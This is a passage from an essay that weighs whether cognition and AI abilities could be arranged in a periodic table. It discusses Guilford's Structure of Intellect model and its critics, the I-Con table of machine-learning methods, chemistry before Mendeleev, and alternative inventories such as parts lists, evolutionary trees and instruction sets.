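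The results for abilities that involve other people's behaviour were poor. With five operations and six products, there should be 30 of them, but the article *J.P. Guilford* reports that his research confirmed only about three. The grid meanwhile kept growing:

| Version | Operations | Contents | Products | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |
| After separating sights from sounds | 5 | 5 | 6 | 150 |
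| After dividing memory in two | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |

*Structure of Intellect (J.P. Guilford)* describes the final version of the model, which added 30 abilities by treating recording a memory and retaining it as different operations. Chemists can't add elements by splitting a category in two, because they have to find each element in a physical sample.

In 1973 John Horn and J. R. Knapp showed that even the places Guilford had filled were doubtful. Factors can be rotated without changing how well they fit the data, and Guilford rotated his towards the pattern his theory predicted. Rotating two factors involves one angle, but rotating 15 involves 15 × 14 / 2 = 105, which gives the analyst a lot of room to make the results match a theory. When Horn and Knapp took data from Guilford's own studies and rotated the factors towards made-up theories that assigned tests to factors at random, those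 theories got about as much support as his.

Their result shows that Guilford's method allowed enough fudging to support him whether he was right or wrong. This makes a good fit worthless as evidence, but it doesn't prove that he was wrong. A better test would leave the analyst less freedom. If Guilford's categories are real, two tests that share both an operation and a content should correlate more than two that share neither, and an analyst can check this without rotating factors.

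*Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) describes a stricter comparison, using seven data sets from Guilford's research. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. When the factors could correlate, Guilford's model fitted better than the one alternative in the study. His categories may therefore contain some information about how tests are related, but the abilities aren't separate in the way he first thought. Fitting better than one alternative is also much weaker evidence than a successful prediction, such as Mendeleev's of the density of germanium.

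### Tables of machine-learning methods

At least one recent table outside cognition has gaps that led to something new. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, arrange more than 23 machine-learning methods in what they call a periodic table. All of the methods learn which items in a set of data belong together, and one formula covers them:

Loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) × log[p(j|i) / q(j|i)]

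- i and j are items, such as two photographs.
- p(j|i) is the probability that j counts as a neighbour of i according to the training signal.
- q(j|i) is the same probability according to what the system has learned.
- The loss measures how far q is from p, and training reduces it.

Suppose the training signal makes photograph B the only neighbour of photograph A. If the system divides its probability equally between B and C, A contributes log(1/0.5), or about 0.69, to the loss. If the system gives B 90%, the contribution drops to log(1/0.9), or about 0.11.

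Each column of the table is a way to define p, and each row is a way to define q. In one column, two altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped and a recoloured one, count as neighbours. In one row, items count as neighbours if the system has put them in the same cluster. The cell where this column and row meet was empty, so Alshammari and colleagues built a method for it and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories.

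The completed method sorted 64.8% of the pictures correctly with a medium-sized network, compared with 58.6% for TEMI, the previous best method. With a small network it led by only one point. *“Periodic table of machine learning” could fuel AI discovery* (MIT News, 2025) reports an improvement of 8%. That figure seems to refer to the largest network, for which TEMI has no published score and the next best method listed is 7.4 points behind.

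The gap in the table accounts for only part of this result. Alshammari and colleagues also borrowed improvements from other parts of the table, such as allowing for the chance that two pictures labelled as unrelated are actually alike. Without these additions, their method scored 63.0% with the medium-sized network, well above TEMI, but 55.5% with the small one, slightly below TEMI.

I-Con is closer to Guilford's grid than to Mendeleev's table. It combines two sets of choices, and researchers can add rows and columns whenever they think of another choice. A few rows can be ordered by the width of a bell curve, but most have no natural order. The formula makes I-Con more useful than Guilford's grid. Once someone has chosen p and q, it specifies a method completely, and an engineer can build the method and measure how well it works. But researchers couldn't tell from the empty place that the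 new method would be good, whereas Mendeleev could estimate germanium's density before anyone had seen it.

A table of cognition on this model would need an equation that covers perceiving, remembering and planning as special cases. Neither Kelly's chart nor Guilford's grid is based on such an equation, so a researcher who finds an empty place in either one has a name to investigate but no instructions for building anything.

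Kris Hammond's earlier Periodic Table of AI was a more modest project. In *The Periodic Table of AI*, Christian quotes Hammond inviting others to help describe machine intelligence by its functional parts rather than by the technology behind them. Hammond hoped to get past arguments about what counts as AI. A common list of functions could help people compare products, but ignoring the technology rules out the kind of explanation chemists found in electrons.

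*Toward Periodic Table of Behavior Part 1* (2021) makes a similar case for psychology, where people often study much the same thing under different names. Agreed terms would save them from repeating one another's work. That is a good reason to want a list of terms, but not to arrange it as a periodic table, since an alphabetical list would serve the same purpose.

### Whether prediction had to wait for the table

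Kelly argued that a theory of intelligence, like the theory of atoms, can't make predictions until researchers know most of the elements, but the history of chemistry before 1869 doesn't support this.

By the early nineteenth century, chemists knew that water always contains hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions by weight, about one to eight. Knowing about these two elements was enough to predict that 2 grams of hydrogen would use up 16 grams of oxygen, and the prediction would have been wrong if it had used up 10. Lavoisier was right that lime contains oxygen when his list had only 23 true elements. Around 1860 the German chemist Hermann Kolbe predicted two new classes of alcohol from his ideas about how atoms join, and other chemists made examples of both within a few years.

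Tables of the elements had gaps even before Mendeleev's. *A Short Story of Germanium* reproduces one that the English chemist John Newlands published in 1864, with an empty place between silicon and tin. The average of those two elements' weights is 73, which is as close to germanium's true weight as Mendeleev's figure.

Mendeleev built his table before all the elements were known. Scerri and Worrall point out that his first version, in 1869, had question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70, for the elements later identified as scandium, gallium and germanium. Two years later the table still had only 62 elements, about two-thirds of those found in nature. That barely fits Kelly's "most", but his reasoning is backwards, because Mendeleev made his predictions from the gaps, and a complete table would have had none.

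He is right that a general theory of intelligence might need a body of facts comparable to the periodic table. In the 1910s and 1920s, physicists relied on the table to work out how electrons are arranged in atoms, because any theory of the atom had to reproduce its rows and groups. But more specific predictions can be tested without such a body of facts. Balda and Kamil could test their prediction about spatial memory in seed-burying birds without knowing any other element of a bird's mind.

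### Other ways to organise an inventory

If cognition has elements but no periodicity, researchers would do better with another kind of inventory. Four candidates would support different predictions.

A *parts list* records what a mind has and lacks. An engineer can predict from the entry "cannot store new long-term memories" that a system will fail at any job that depends on what happened yesterday, whether the job is nursing or bookkeeping. *A Functional Typology of Cognitive Capabilities* similarly groups capabilities into rings rather than a table, and classifies AI systems by the rings they cover, such as social or persistent capabilities. Under this scheme, two systems with equal test scores may differ in kind and need different safety measures. A parts list is easy to extend, but it doesn't show which parts are still missing from it.

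An *evolutionary tree* arranges abilities by descent. If three closely related species can all recognise themselves in a mirror, an untested fourth probably can too, and their common ancestor probably could. If crows and apes share an ability that most of the species between them on the tree lack, it probably evolved twice. The tree suits animals better than machines, since engineers can copy a component from one system into an unrelated one. It could still be useful for AI models adapted from the same original, because they are likely to inherit the same weaknesses.

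An *instruction set* is the list of basic operations a computer processor can carry out. Taatgen's elements for comparing and copying are the nearest thing to one in psychology. A researcher who knew the instructions for two tasks could predict which takes longer and how much practice at one would help with the other. However, a missing instruction may be hard to notice. A processor that can't multiply can still get the right answer by adding repeatedly, but more slowly. If minds are like this, one that lacks an element may still succeed at every task that normally uses it, and researchers would have to look for the loss in how long the tasks take. Another problem is that different instruction sets can do the same work.

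Kelly named his essay after the periodic table, but he says molecules in a cell are a better analogy than chemical elements. Biologists describe a cell's chemistry as a network of reactions. The important information is which molecules turn into which others, and biologists can use it to predict what happens when one reaction stops. For example, people with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria lack a working enzyme that turns one amino acid, phenylalanine, into another, tyrosine, so phenylalanine builds up in their blood and tyrosine runs short.

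Kelly's chart already has stages, and it might be more useful with arrows showing which elements feed into which others. If estimating uncertainty feeds into verification, as the Safety column suggests, then disrupting an AI's estimates of its own uncertainty should make it worse at deciding what to verify. Disrupting verification should affect those estimates only after the first cycle. An engineer could test both predictions on an existing system, even while most of the other elements are unknown.
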